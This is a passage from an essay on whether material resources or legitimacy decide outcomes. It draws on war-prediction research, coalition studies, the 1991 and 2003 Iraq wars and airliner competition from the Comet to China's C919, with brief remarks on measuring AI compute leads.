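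Two of Beckley's four winners later lost a larger war. Germany forced Russia to make peace in March 1918 but lost to Britain, France, the United States and their partners eight months later. Japan occupied much of eastern China but never made the Chinese government surrender, and in 1945 it lost to the United States and its allies. Even a careful comparison of two states' resources leaves out other states that might join the war.

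A better measure also does not explain the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. American income per person in 2020 was more than a hundred times Afghanistan's, so Beckley's measure widens the thousandfold gap between the two economies to more than 100,000 to one. That makes the Taliban's victory even more surprising than it was on Arreguín-Toft's formula. Beckley answers that war outcomes are a poor test of military power, since a much weaker state seldom fights unless it cares more than its opponent. He is probably right. But predicting what a lead in resources will achieve requires predicting the outcome, which depends partly on determination.

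### What a machine can learn from the same six numbers

A *militarized dispute* is a confrontation in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most stop well short of war, so they include some of the quiet concessions missing from lists of wars. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the capability ratio, which compares two countries' resources, was barely better than random guessing at predicting how these disputes end. This is partly because most end in stalemate, which the ratio isn't well suited to predicting.

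Carroll and Kenkel then applied machine learning to the raw data behind CINC. They used several algorithms to find the combinations of the six resources that best matched the results of past disputes, rather than averaging the resources. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates the chance that each of two states wins a dispute, or that neither does. They found that it predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. They also re-ran 18 published studies with the DOE score in place of the ratio, and the new score usually fitted the data better.

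"An order of magnitude better" means removing ten times as much of the error left by guessing, not being right ten times as often. For illustration, if the capability ratio removed 1 percent of that error, a score ten times as good would remove 10 percent and leave the other 90. So material resources predict much more than CINC suggests, but a lot remains unexplained.

The result supports the materialist case because the DOE score contains no information about morale, legitimacy or leadership. Averaging the six resources loses much of the useful information in them. Changing the weights wouldn't have recovered it, since Fisunoglu and colleagues report that different weights make little difference to CINC. The value of one resource probably depends on how much a state has of the others. An average rises with another million soldiers whether or not the country has the steel to arm them. In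 the First World War, for example, Russia sent some of its men into battle without rifles.

A machine-learned score is hard to interpret. It can put a state's chance of winning at 30 percent with no reason that a planner could act on. Its accuracy also depends on future disputes resembling past ones.

Mark Souva, another political scientist, dealt more directly with the problem of arming soldiers. His measure of *material military power*, published in 2023, covers 1865 to 2019 and is based on the armed forces themselves, including their warships and combat aircraft. Steel output and city populations matter only because a state might turn them into weapons, so counting the weapons removes a source of error. This should help most in a short war, when both sides fight with what they already have. In a long war they use up their stocks, and factories, which Souva's measure gives less weight,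 become important again.

### Biddle's argument about how armies fight

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, argued that the standard material measures predict military results little better than a coin flip, and that how armies use their forces matters more than their numbers or technology. Modern weapons are so lethal that troops in the open will die whatever equipment they have. The armies that succeed use what he calls the *modern system*. Their soldiers take cover, spread out, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. These armies also combine infantry, tanks and artillery, and when defending, they arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve.

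His evidence includes two battles in which material strength predicted the result poorly. In March 1918 the German army attacked the British in northern France with no great advantage in numbers and hardly any tanks. Earlier offensives on the Western Front had gained a few miles with very heavy casualties, but this one advanced about 40 miles in two weeks. The Germans had adopted the new methods, while the British had too many men in their forward positions and an unfinished defence behind them. In Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with three armoured divisions after a huge air bombardment. They had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but gained only about seven miles and lost hundreds of tanks to a deep, well-concealed defence.

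Biddle's third case is the Gulf War of 1991. The most accurate forecast of American casualties was three times too high, the next best was six times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Biddle thinks the forecasters missed how badly the Iraqis would fight. Iraqi units dug poor positions and often failed to post sentries, and American technology let US forces exploit these mistakes. When analysts re-ran one tank battle on a computer with the same American equipment but more competent Iraqis, American losses rose sharply. The material balance still pointed to the right winner, and hardly anyone had expected Iraq to win, but it was a poor guide to how many casualties the US would suffer.

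Beckley considers Biddle's statistical test unfair. Biddle checked whether states with more resources suffered fewer casualties relative to their opponents, but a country with a large army may accept heavy losses and still win. Beckley argues that how well each soldier fights should depend on resources per person. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more economically developed side consistently did better soldier for soldier. Once Beckley took development into account, culture and education no longer seemed to matter, and democracies fought slightly worse than other states.

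Money may therefore buy much of what Biddle describes, such as long training, reliable equipment and skilled officers. But the battles of 1918 and 1944 were between Germany and Britain, both rich industrial countries, so a difference in development can't explain the results. Wealth probably explains most of the difference in how well armies fight when one side is much richer. Between rivals at a similar level of development, how each uses its resources can easily outweigh a moderate material lead.

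### What to expect from a count of chips or researchers

A count of AI chips is a gross measure in Beckley's sense, because most of the chips may be used for something other than the contest. Suppose one country has a million chips and uses 80 percent of them to serve customers, while its rival has 500,000 and uses half of them that way. The first country has twice as many chips in total but only 200,000 left for developing better models, compared with its rival's 250,000. Serving customers is still useful, because it brings in revenue and spreads the technology.

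Chips and researchers probably also depend on each other, much as soldiers depend on steel. A thousand extra researchers may add little if they have no chips to run experiments on, and a new data centre may add little without people who know how to use it. Adding a country's share of chips to its share of researchers, as CINC would, hides this dependence.

Kitchen suggests asking whether the advantage that matters in a particular contest is rank, the size of the gap, or the distance from the best technology available. A small lead in chips might matter a great deal if only the leader in AI benefits, but even a large lead might change little if a model slightly behind the best is good enough for most armies and firms. The chip count is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in.

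A large lead in compute, such as the one the United States now has, is still good evidence about capability. It should help predict who can train the largest models, run the most copies of them and run the most experiments, including ones that fail. The prediction should be more reliable when the lead is large and has lasted for years, and when the chips are of similar quality and have enough electricity. A lead of 10 or 20 percent is much weaker evidence, because differences in skill could cancel it out.

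Counting chips is much less useful for predicting whether another government will make a concession, adopt a safety rule or stop buying from a competitor. Those decisions depend on what that government wants and who else might help it. Kitchen notes that a more powerful but less committed state may win at first but then lose focus, while the more committed state keeps returning to the issue. He also warns that officials can start to treat raising the number as the goal. In Vietnam, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead as a key measure of progress, but high counts did not bring the United States closer to its goal in the war.

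Carroll and Kenkel could improve on CINC because they had nearly two centuries of disputes to learn how resources combine. There is no similar record of AI contests, so anyone who combines chips, energy, money and researchers into an index has to guess how much each one matters.

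## Coalitions, balancing and legitimacy in war, 1816 to 2003

The result of a war can depend on who else joins it, as Germany's defeat in 1918 showed. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, 2015) examines how much partners matter in wars and militarized disputes from 1816 to 2000. The title comes from the idea that the person with the most friends in the bar wins the fight.

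They treated each state in a conflict as a separate case and measured its coalition by the number of other states fighting on its side, with or without a treaty, and by those partners' combined CINC score, the standard index of national resources. They then estimated each state's chances of defeat, stalemate and victory, taking account of its own strength, its opponents' strength, the quality of its troops and whether it was a democracy.

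States with more partners won more often. The table below shows roughly how much more often for a state that would have an even chance of winning a war alone. It is calculated from estimates in the article's appendix, *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory*. The middle column assumes that each partner helps about as much as the one before, and the right-hand column assumes that the first few help most.

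| Partners | Chance of victory, equal help | Chance of victory, first few help most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 57% |
| 3 | 55% | 63% |
| 10 | 66% | 72% |

One typical partner changes the odds only a little, but a large coalition changes them a lot. The estimates for wars are less certain than those for disputes because they rest on about 340 cases from fewer than a hundred wars, with more than twenty of those cases from the Second World War. When Graham and colleagues also accounted for which side started the war, the effect of the number of partners in wars became too uncertain to distinguish confidently from zero, though it remained clear in the larger sample of about 4,000 cases from disputes.

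### Why democracies win

In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Graham and colleagues note that democracies win almost all the wars they start and about two-thirds of those in which they are the target. Other researchers had attributed this success to better soldiers or fuller mobilisation. Graham and colleagues found that democracies also have more partners in war, and their estimates imply that a democracy fights alongside two to three times as many as a comparable autocracy.

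To see how much of the democratic advantage this explains, they estimated two equations together, one for whether a state has partners and one for whether it wins. This allows for unmeasured factors, such as skilled diplomacy, that might affect both. In most versions, democracy had almost no remaining effect on victory once the number of partners was included. The exception was a revised list of wars, in which democracy still mattered and the number of partners did not, although the partners' combined resources did. Desch's *Democracy and Victory* had similarly concluded, from a review of major wars since 1815, that a state's type of government hardly matters to the result.

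Graham and colleagues think democracies find partners more easily because they tend to fight for things others can share, such as open sea lanes or secure borders. A state that fights for territory has to divide it with anyone who helps. During the Korean War, more than twenty countries helped resist the North's invasion. When South Korea later wanted to fight on for more land, none of its partners would support it.

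### Joining the side that is winning

A large coalition may result from success as well as cause it. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, four days before German troops entered Paris. Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945, in time to qualify for the conference that founded the United Nations. Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that states often join the stronger side for gain and not just out of fear. If many states do this, winners will have many partners even if those partners contribute nothing.

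About half the participants in the wars that Graham and colleagues studied joined after the start. To test whether these joiners accounted for the link between partners and victory, the researchers analysed them separately from the original participants. The estimated effect of each wartime partner was more than twice as large among original participants as among joiners, which suggests that late arrivals do not explain the link.

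This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. A state can forecast the winner before the fighting starts as well as after, and an attacker may wait until it has enough support to be confident of winning. Dropping a late joiner as a case also may not remove it from the partner counts of the states it joined. A better test would count only partners that committed before anyone could foresee the war. Graham and colleagues tested whether the link could be due to chance by shuffling the partner counts 1,000 times and re-running the analysis. The real link was stronger than any the shuffling produced, but this can't show which way the causation runs.

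It's also unclear whether partners contribute anything beyond material resources. Graham and colleagues suggest that they may add legitimacy or confidence, but they entered the number of partners and the partners' resources in separate models, so they can't estimate how much an additional partner helps when the partners' total resources stay the same. In one of their models of wars, a given amount of partners' resources added about four-fifths as much to the chance of victory as the same amount of a state's own, though the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be equal. On this evidence, partners help mostly by adding material resources.

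Coalitions also waste some of their combined strength because their members are reluctant to take orders from one another. Morey (2018), in *Centralized Command*, found that coalitions in wars since 1816 did better when members gave up more control. In the First World War, the western allies kept their armies under separate national command until the German offensive of spring 1918 frightened them into accepting the French general Ferdinand Foch as supreme commander. *Better Together or Alone* (2018), a presentation based on data from individual battles, argues that fighting alongside allies helps non-democracies more than democracies, which already fight well and tend to form unwieldy coalitions.

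### When states ally against the strongest

If partners are this useful, it matters whether a leading state tends to attract them or drive them away. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of the balance of power, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that it drives them away, and later wrote that "success leads to failure" in international politics (quoted in Schweller). No higher authority protects states, so each must worry about what a much stronger state might do later, whatever it intends now. Weaker states therefore arm themselves or join together against it.

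Stephen Walt revised this theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone, and that the threat a state poses depends on its power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Balance-of-power theory has trouble explaining why Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was richer than the Soviet Union. In Walt's view, they feared the Soviet Union more because its army was nearby and its government seemed more dangerous.

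Walt's theory fits more cases but predicts less, because scholars often judge intentions after seeing who allied with whom, whereas anyone can count ships before a war. It also isn't a theory of legitimacy, since a country may regard a distant power as harmless without thinking it has any right to lead.

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) used five centuries of alliances to test whether states respond differently to land powers and sea powers. They argue that large armies frighten other great powers because armies can cross borders, seize territory and overthrow governments. Coalitions formed against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler for this reason. A leading sea power has a smaller army and mainly wants access to markets. Its rivals may resent its terms of trade, but they fear those terms much less than an invasion.

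"Balancing on Land and at Sea" (Levy and Thompson, 2010) reports that great powers often formed coalitions against the strongest land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and great powers were more likely to ally with it than against it. Some wanted help against a neighbour, some wanted trade, and some expected to share in the spoils of a victory, a motive that complicates the study of coalition size.

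The finding rests on a few leading sea powers, mainly the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. It also has exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain. And the theory concerns relations between great powers. Britain conquered much of India and forced open China's ports, so its naval lead did harm other countries. The other great powers tolerated that lead mainly because Britain wasn't doing the same to them.

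### A lead too large to balance

William Wohlforth makes the strongest materialist claim about alliances, that a state's lead can become so large that other states stop balancing against it. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) argued that American dominance after the Cold War was peaceful and durable, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal from world affairs.

Simple arithmetic shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose a leader has 45 percent of the world's military power and three rivals share the other 55 percent. If the rivals lose a fifth of their combined strength to poor coordination, they are left with 44 percent, slightly less than the leader has. If one of them stays out, they fall further behind. Each rival can foresee this, so none wants to be the first to provoke the leader.

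Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, argued that the United States led in every important kind of power at once, whereas earlier leaders had dominated either at sea or on land. It planned to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, using only 3.5 percent of its GDP. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest.

Geography helped too, because oceans separate the United States from other great powers, whereas China, Russia, Japan and Germany all have powerful neighbours. If any of them armed itself to match America, it would alarm those neighbours first. Brooks and Wohlforth added that past coalitions stopped states from becoming dominant, and that none had formed to bring down a state that already was. They dismissed the "strategic partnership" between Russia and China as mostly talk, since it had required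 little sacrifice from either. Military spending by most major powers had been falling relative to GDP since 1995, which is inconsistent with balancing.

Levy and Thompson would expect little balancing against the United States because it is a sea power, Walt because it is far away, and Wohlforth because it is too strong. All three conditions held in the 1990s, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the size of the American lead from the effects of sea power and distance.

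Realists also disagree about what counts as balancing. Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, argues that people who look only for military alliances miss quieter forms, such as "leash-slipping", in which a state builds up its own forces to act without American help or permission. Others describe *soft balancing*, which uses diplomacy, international institutions and law to make the leading state's policies more difficult or expensive to carry out. These broader definitions risk counting any disagreement as balancing. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, doubts that the evidence supports more than a weak version of balance-of-power theory.

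Even if a large enough lead deters balancing, it does so only while it lasts. Wohlforth's prediction held for at least a decade, but the American lead shrank. Brooks and Wohlforth expected countries such as China to need at least a generation to become rich, and cited a Chinese intelligence forecast that China would have about a third to a half of American capabilities in 2020. A more recent article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the United States now faces growing pressure from counterbalancing, citing official doubts about whether it can still meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time.

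### Leaders who accept limits on their power

John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, offers an explanation that depends less on the size of the lead. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied how the winners of major wars used their sudden advantage in 1815, 1919, 1945 and after the Cold War. He argued that the most successful winners tied themselves to rules and institutions that gave weaker states a say in decisions and some protection from being dominated or abandoned. In return, the weaker states accepted the leader's order, and they had less reason to balance against it.

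The leader gives up some freedom while it is strongest, and in return gets an order that is easier to enforce and may outlast its lead. After 1945 the United States worked through NATO, the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. Ikenberry thinks American promises of restraint were more believable because the United States was a democracy, so foreign governments could see how it made decisions and lobby to change them. His best evidence is that NATO survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. If only fear of Moscow had held its members together, they should have drifted apart.

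Realists reply that institutions do little to limit strong states, which create them and ignore them when they become inconvenient. President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971 without consulting America's allies, although the link was central to the monetary system the United States had helped to design. Waltz argued that NATO survived because Washington wanted to keep its influence over European defence policy. Members also had selfish reasons to stay, including protection that the United States largely paid for.

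Both accounts fit the years when the United States was both powerful and restrained. When a leader keeps its power but acts without the consent of others, some of its followers should stop helping if restraint matters, but they should carry on much as before if only power matters. The two American wars against Iraq come unusually close to testing this, because the United States fought the same opponent twelve years apart.

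### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion and imposed sanctions within days, and in November it authorised member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq didn't leave by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

Graham and colleagues list 32 countries in the coalition against Iraq, including Syria and other Arab states that seldom cooperated with Washington. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, members from outside the region averaged 9.29, against 6.29 for the whole coalition. This fits their view that distant democracies will fight for a principle such as the security of borders, while neighbours have more direct interests. The United States sent about 540,000 troops and its partners more than 200,000. Saudi Arabia provided the bases for the ground attack, and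 Turkey let American aircraft strike Iraq from its territory.

Partners also paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the war cost the United States. About three-fifths of that money came from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which had the most to lose from an Iraqi victory, so it is weaker evidence for legitimacy than it looks. Washington also cancelled around $7 billion of Egypt's military debt and cut aid to Yemen after the vote. Japan's and Germany's contributions are better evidence, since they paid billions for a war far from their borders, although both were under heavy American pressure and depended on the United States for protection.

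The air campaign lasted about six weeks and the ground war 100 hours. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and then stopped. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that a march on Baghdad would have broken up the coalition and exceeded the UN mandate. The conditions that attracted so many partners also limited what the United States could do after winning, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

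### The Iraq War of 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to cooperate with weapons inspectors and warned of "serious consequences". The United States and Britain then sought a second resolution to clear the way for an invasion. They withdrew it in March 2003, when they lacked the nine votes it needed and France was threatening a veto. The White House listed nearly fifty countries in its "coalition of the willing", but only Britain, Australia and Poland sent significant combat forces to join the Americans in the invasion.

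| | Gulf War, 1991 | Iraq War, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| UN authorisation for the attack | Yes | No |
| Countries with forces in the initial campaign | 32 | 4 main contributors |
| American troops | About 540,000 | About 250,000 |
| Partners' troops | More than 200,000 | Nearly 50,000 |
| American costs paid by partners | Almost 90% | Very little |
| Turkey | Allowed air strikes from its bases | Refused passage to ground troops |
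| Time to defeat Iraq's army | About six weeks | About three weeks |

The lack of support had its clearest effect in Turkey. American planners wanted to send the 4th Infantry Division through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north. The United States offered about $6 billion in grants, which Turkey could have used to obtain much larger loans. The Turkish government asked parliament to approve up to 62,000 American troops. On 1 March 2003, 264 members voted in favour and 250 against, but 19 abstained, so the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. Polls had shown that the great majority of Turks opposed the war.

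American money and pressure nearly opened the route through Turkey, but they were not enough. Legitimacy only partly explains the refusal. Turks also feared another economic shock like the one after 1991, and their leaders worried that the war would lead to a Kurdish state on the border. Still, members of parliament could point to the lack of a UN mandate, and fairly small considerations could have decided a vote this close. Although the United States was far stronger, it had no acceptable way to force an ally to let its army through.

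The refusal changed the campaign but not its initial outcome. Ships carrying the division's equipment had to sail around to Kuwait, so the division missed most of the fighting. About a thousand American paratroopers landed in northern Iraq instead and fought alongside Kurdish forces. Baghdad fell on 9 April, less than three weeks after the invasion began. Iraq's army was less than half its 1990 size and had endured years of sanctions, so the Americans could beat it with fewer troops and very few partners.

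### Foreign opinion and the cost of the occupation

To look for a pattern beyond Turkey, the political scientists Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi combined surveys from 58 countries with their governments' decisions in 2003. In *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), they found that governments were more likely to commit troops to Iraq where the public thought better of American foreign policy. The effect was large even after they accounted for material influences. Public opinion had much smaller effects on votes in the UN General Assembly and on policy towards the International Criminal Court, probably because most voters paid less attention to those issues.

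This is some of the best evidence that approval can change what governments do. But it covers only one year, and popular leaders can shape opinion as well as follow it. Approving of a policy is also not quite the same as believing that others ought to accept it. Some governments ignored their voters. Spain's government supported the war despite overwhelming public opposition and sent troops for the occupation. It lost an election in March 2004, days after terrorists killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid, and the new government withdrew the troops.

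The United States needed more help after Baghdad fell, because occupying a country takes more people than defeating its army. In July 2003 India turned down an American request for about 17,000 soldiers, but said it would reconsider if there were an explicit UN mandate. The Security Council authorised a multinational force in October, and India still didn't send troops. Either India had used the lack of a mandate as an excuse, or the growing insurgency had made the mission less attractive by then. Hurd warns that leaders' accounts of their own motives are unreliable, so we can't simply accept India's stated reason.

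The United States spent roughly $800 billion in Iraq by the end of 2011 and lost nearly 4,500 troops, compared with fewer than 400 in the Gulf War. Its partners' contribution to the occupation peaked at about 25,000 troops, and they paid for little of the American effort. Matching their 1991 share of the cost would have brought the American bill below $100 billion, but no group of countries was likely to pay $700 billion for an occupation, with or without a UN vote. The Gulf monarchies were also not trying to reverse an invasion of one of their own in 2003, as they had been in 1991.

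The two wars probably differed in length and cost mostly because their aims differed. In 1991 the United States wanted to remove the Iraqi army from Kuwait, whose government wanted to return. In 2003 it overthrew Iraq's government and had to replace it, a kind of goal that Cianciara associates with defeat. A UN mandate might have brought more troops and money for the occupation, but the mandate in Afghanistan didn't prevent a twenty-year war. Whether Iraqis accepted the new order mattered more for how long the fighting lasted. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of armed men without jobs or a reason to support that order, and some joined the insurgency.

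## Aircraft and space programmes, 1952 to 2026

Civil aviation is a good test of how much a technical lead is worth when the leader needs other people's agreement. Unlike an army, which can defeat an opponent without its consent, a country selling airliners needs airlines to want them and governments to allow the flights.

### Britain's head start in jet airliners

On 2 May 1952 the British state airline BOAC began flying the de Havilland Comet from London to Johannesburg. It was the first jet airliner in service, more than six years ahead of any American one, and even the American airline Pan Am ordered some. In early 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. Investigators found that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin until the metal cracked. Airlines had to wait until 1958 for a redesigned version, the Comet 4.

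BOAC opened the first transatlantic jet service with the Comet 4 on 4 October 1958, three weeks before Pan Am began its own with the Boeing 707. Being first hardly mattered, because the 707 was faster and carried about twice as many passengers, so each seat cost less to fly. De Havilland built 114 Comets in all. Boeing built 1,010 aircraft of the 707 family, and its American competitor Douglas built 556 DC-8s.

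The Comet's accidents are only part of the explanation. Boeing had learned to build large jets by making bombers for the US Air Force, and in 1954 it flew a $16 million prototype that could become either an airliner or a military tanker. Boeing had no customer for it, but within weeks the Air Force ordered tankers, and it eventually bought more than 700. Those orders paid for engineering and tooling that Boeing could also use for the 707. Boeing had four years, too, to study why the Comet had failed. This supports the view that resources decide races, because American money and a much bigger home market outweighed Britain's head start.

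### Concorde

Britain and France then tried to regain the lead with a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which they agreed by treaty in 1962 to build at an estimated cost of £70 million. The Soviet Tu-144 flew two months before Concorde but carried passengers for less than a year, and Congress stopped funding the American rival, the Boeing 2707, in 1971. Concorde entered service in 1976 and had no competitor for most of the next 27 years, but almost no airlines bought it. Sixteen airlines held options on 74 aircraft when it first flew in 1969, but only the British and French state airlines took up their options, and they flew 14 between them.

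One reason was cost, since Concorde had about 100 seats and used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 needed to carry more than three times as many people. Another was noise, because a supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged for military jets to make these booms over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and several other countries had similar rules. Concorde could then fly at supersonic speed only over oceans, and it lacked the range to cross the Pacific without stopping.

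Concorde also had trouble getting landing rights. New York's airport authority kept it out until late 1977, when the authority lost in court. That December, its flights between London and Singapore stopped after three return trips because Malaysia objected to the noise.

Cost probably did Concorde the most damage. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, before the American ban took effect and before oil prices soared that autumn. But the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so the airlines could anticipate it, and fewer routes meant fewer aircraft to share the cost of development. A £1 billion development cost works out at about £71 million per aircraft over 14 aircraft, compared with about £7 million over 150. The dispute over New York did less harm, since the route opened and later made money.

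People under the flight paths heard Concorde's noise and gained nothing from the aircraft, so they objected more out of self-interest than out of doubt about its legitimacy. Still, Britain and France could not make foreign governments accept it.

### How Airbus caught up with Boeing

French and West German firms set up the consortium Airbus Industrie in 1970 with a more ordinary aim. Its first aircraft, the A300, was a twin-engine wide-body for short and medium distances, while competing American aircraft had three or four engines. The table below gives Airbus's approximate share of combined Airbus and Boeing deliveries. Other makers, mainly McDonnell Douglas, also sold many aircraft before 1997, so Airbus's share of the whole market in the early periods was smaller than the table shows.

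| Period | Airbus's share of the two firms' deliveries |
|---|---|
| 1974–1979 | 7% |
| 1980s | 17% |
| 1990s | 30% |
| 2000s | 49% |
| 2010s | 51% |
| 2020–2025 | 63% |

The partners divided the work according to what each could do. France made the cockpit and assembled the aircraft, Germany made most of the fuselage, Britain made the wings, and Spain's CASA made the tailplane after joining in 1971. The engines were American. Much of the alliance's contribution was material, because no European firm had enough money or a big enough home market to match Boeing by itself.

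Governments also lent Airbus much of the money to develop each new model. Airbus repaid these launch loans through a levy on every aircraft sold, so it owed much less if the model failed. Suppose a government lends €1 billion and collects €2 million per aircraft. It recovers the loan after 500 sales but loses €600 million if Airbus sells only 200. In 2010 a World Trade Organization panel found that Airbus could not have launched all its models when and as it did without this support. The organisation later found that Boeing had also received unlawful subsidies, including through American research programmes.

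Airbus's first customers were nearly captive. The French state owned Air France, which put the A300 into service in 1974, and the West German state owned most of Lufthansa. Their orders gave Airbus a flying record to show other airlines, but did not keep its factories busy. Airbus went about 16 months without a sale in 1976 and 1977, and unsold aircraft sat on the tarmac in Toulouse. It then lent four A300s to Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, for six months at almost no charge. Eastern liked their low fuel use and ordered 23 in 1978.

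Lockheed's experience suggests how much its governments' patience helped Airbus. Lockheed's TriStar was a technically advanced wide-body of about the same age as the A300, and by 1981 Lockheed had delivered more TriStars than Airbus had A300s. But it had lost around $2.5 billion on them, and that year it decided to stop making airliners. Airbus also lost money for years, but its governments kept funding it, and it later launched the A320, now the best-selling airliner ever.

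Britain's part in Airbus helps to separate the effects of technical skill from those of political commitment. The British government left the project in 1969, doubting that the A300 would sell, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed as a subcontractor and designed the wings, partly with West German money. Airbus therefore kept British skill, though it did not regain the British government's support until 1979. It could hardly have continued if the French and West German governments had left as well.

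Concorde had as much political commitment as Airbus. Its treaty contained no exit clause, and British ministers who wanted to cancel it in 1964 feared that France would take them to the International Court of Justice. It also had captive buyers. Commitment kept both projects going through bad years, but only Airbus was making aircraft that saved airlines money. Airbus rose because its partners pooled their resources and waited more than a decade for results.

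### Certification and the 737 MAX

Part of Airbus's lead in the 2020s comes from a loss of trust in Boeing. An airline can't check the design of an aircraft with millions of parts, so it relies on a regulator. The regulator in the country where the aircraft is made studies the design and test results, then issues a type certificate. Other regulators decide whether to accept that certificate or repeat some of the work. Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* (2026) notes that an aircraft generally can't enter a market without the local authority's certification.

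Certification is a form of technical legitimacy, the belief that others should accept a body's judgement because the body is competent and independent. Although the law requires airlines to obey their own regulator, nothing compels that regulator to trust foreign ones. For decades, most regulators abroad trusted the FAA and accepted its certificates with limited checks.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work and hadn't fully understood how powerful the software was.

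China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

Two similar crashes in five months were alarming enough for other governments to ground the MAX even if they trusted the FAA. China was also in a trade war with the United States, though Britain, Australia and Canada were not. But they would normally have waited for the regulator of the country that built the aircraft. The distrust was clearer afterwards, when the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did its own review and took until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume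 flights until 2023. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, although it had as many factories and engineers as before. Faulty design began the crisis, and the loss of acceptance abroad made it longer and more expensive.

### China's C919

The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) builds the C919 to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2020 that the programme had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state support. COMAC also has a much larger captive market than early Airbus ever had. Air Data News puts firm orders from China's three big state airlines at more than 300.

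China does not yet have a suitable engine of its own in service for the C919. In 2009 COMAC chose the LEAP-1C, made by GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, as the aircraft's only Western engine, according to GE Aerospace. The engine is a *chokepoint*, as advanced chips are in AI. In May 2025 Washington suspended some licences to supply COMAC in response to Chinese limits on critical mineral exports, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (2025). It let shipments resume in early July as part of a deal to restore supplies of rare-earth magnets, according to Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025). Each country could cut off something the other needed, so the United States gained little more from its lead in engines than a return to normal trade.

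ch-aviation reported that COMAC delivered 15 C919s in 2025, against an initial target of 75 and a revised target of 28. An interruption of several weeks can't explain most of that shortfall, and COMAC was also short of workers and waiting for other foreign parts. The interruption may weaken American leverage in the longer term, because COMAC is reorganising its supply chain and a Chinese engine, the CJ-1000A, is approaching certification.

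The C919 is also hard to sell abroad. China certified it in 2022, but most international airlines want approval from EASA or the FAA before they consider a new aircraft. COMAC hoped for European approval by 2025. In April of that year EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said approval could take three to six years but that the company would succeed, according to AviTrader's *EASA* (2025). In July 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) cited two unnamed sources who said European test pilots were finishing their flights and had found no major hardware risks. The flights are part of the third of four steps, and the sources warned that approval was not imminent. In November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described the process as taking several years.

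China held up about 20 new Airbus jets in early 2026, apparently to pressure EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, into approving China's C919 airliner, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026). The delay was the main reason Airbus built up about €5 billion of inventory in the first quarter, according to The Manila Times' *China stalls Airbus delivery approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets* (2026). China later released the aircraft, but EASA had still not approved the C919. Pressure is a poor way to get such approval, since airlines value EASA's certificate partly because they think nobody can force the agency to issue one.

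EASA may have a conflict of interest, because Airbus is European and would face the new competition. But European airlines show little sign of impatience. Fortune (2024) reported that none had asked EASA to speed up the work so they could order the aircraft.

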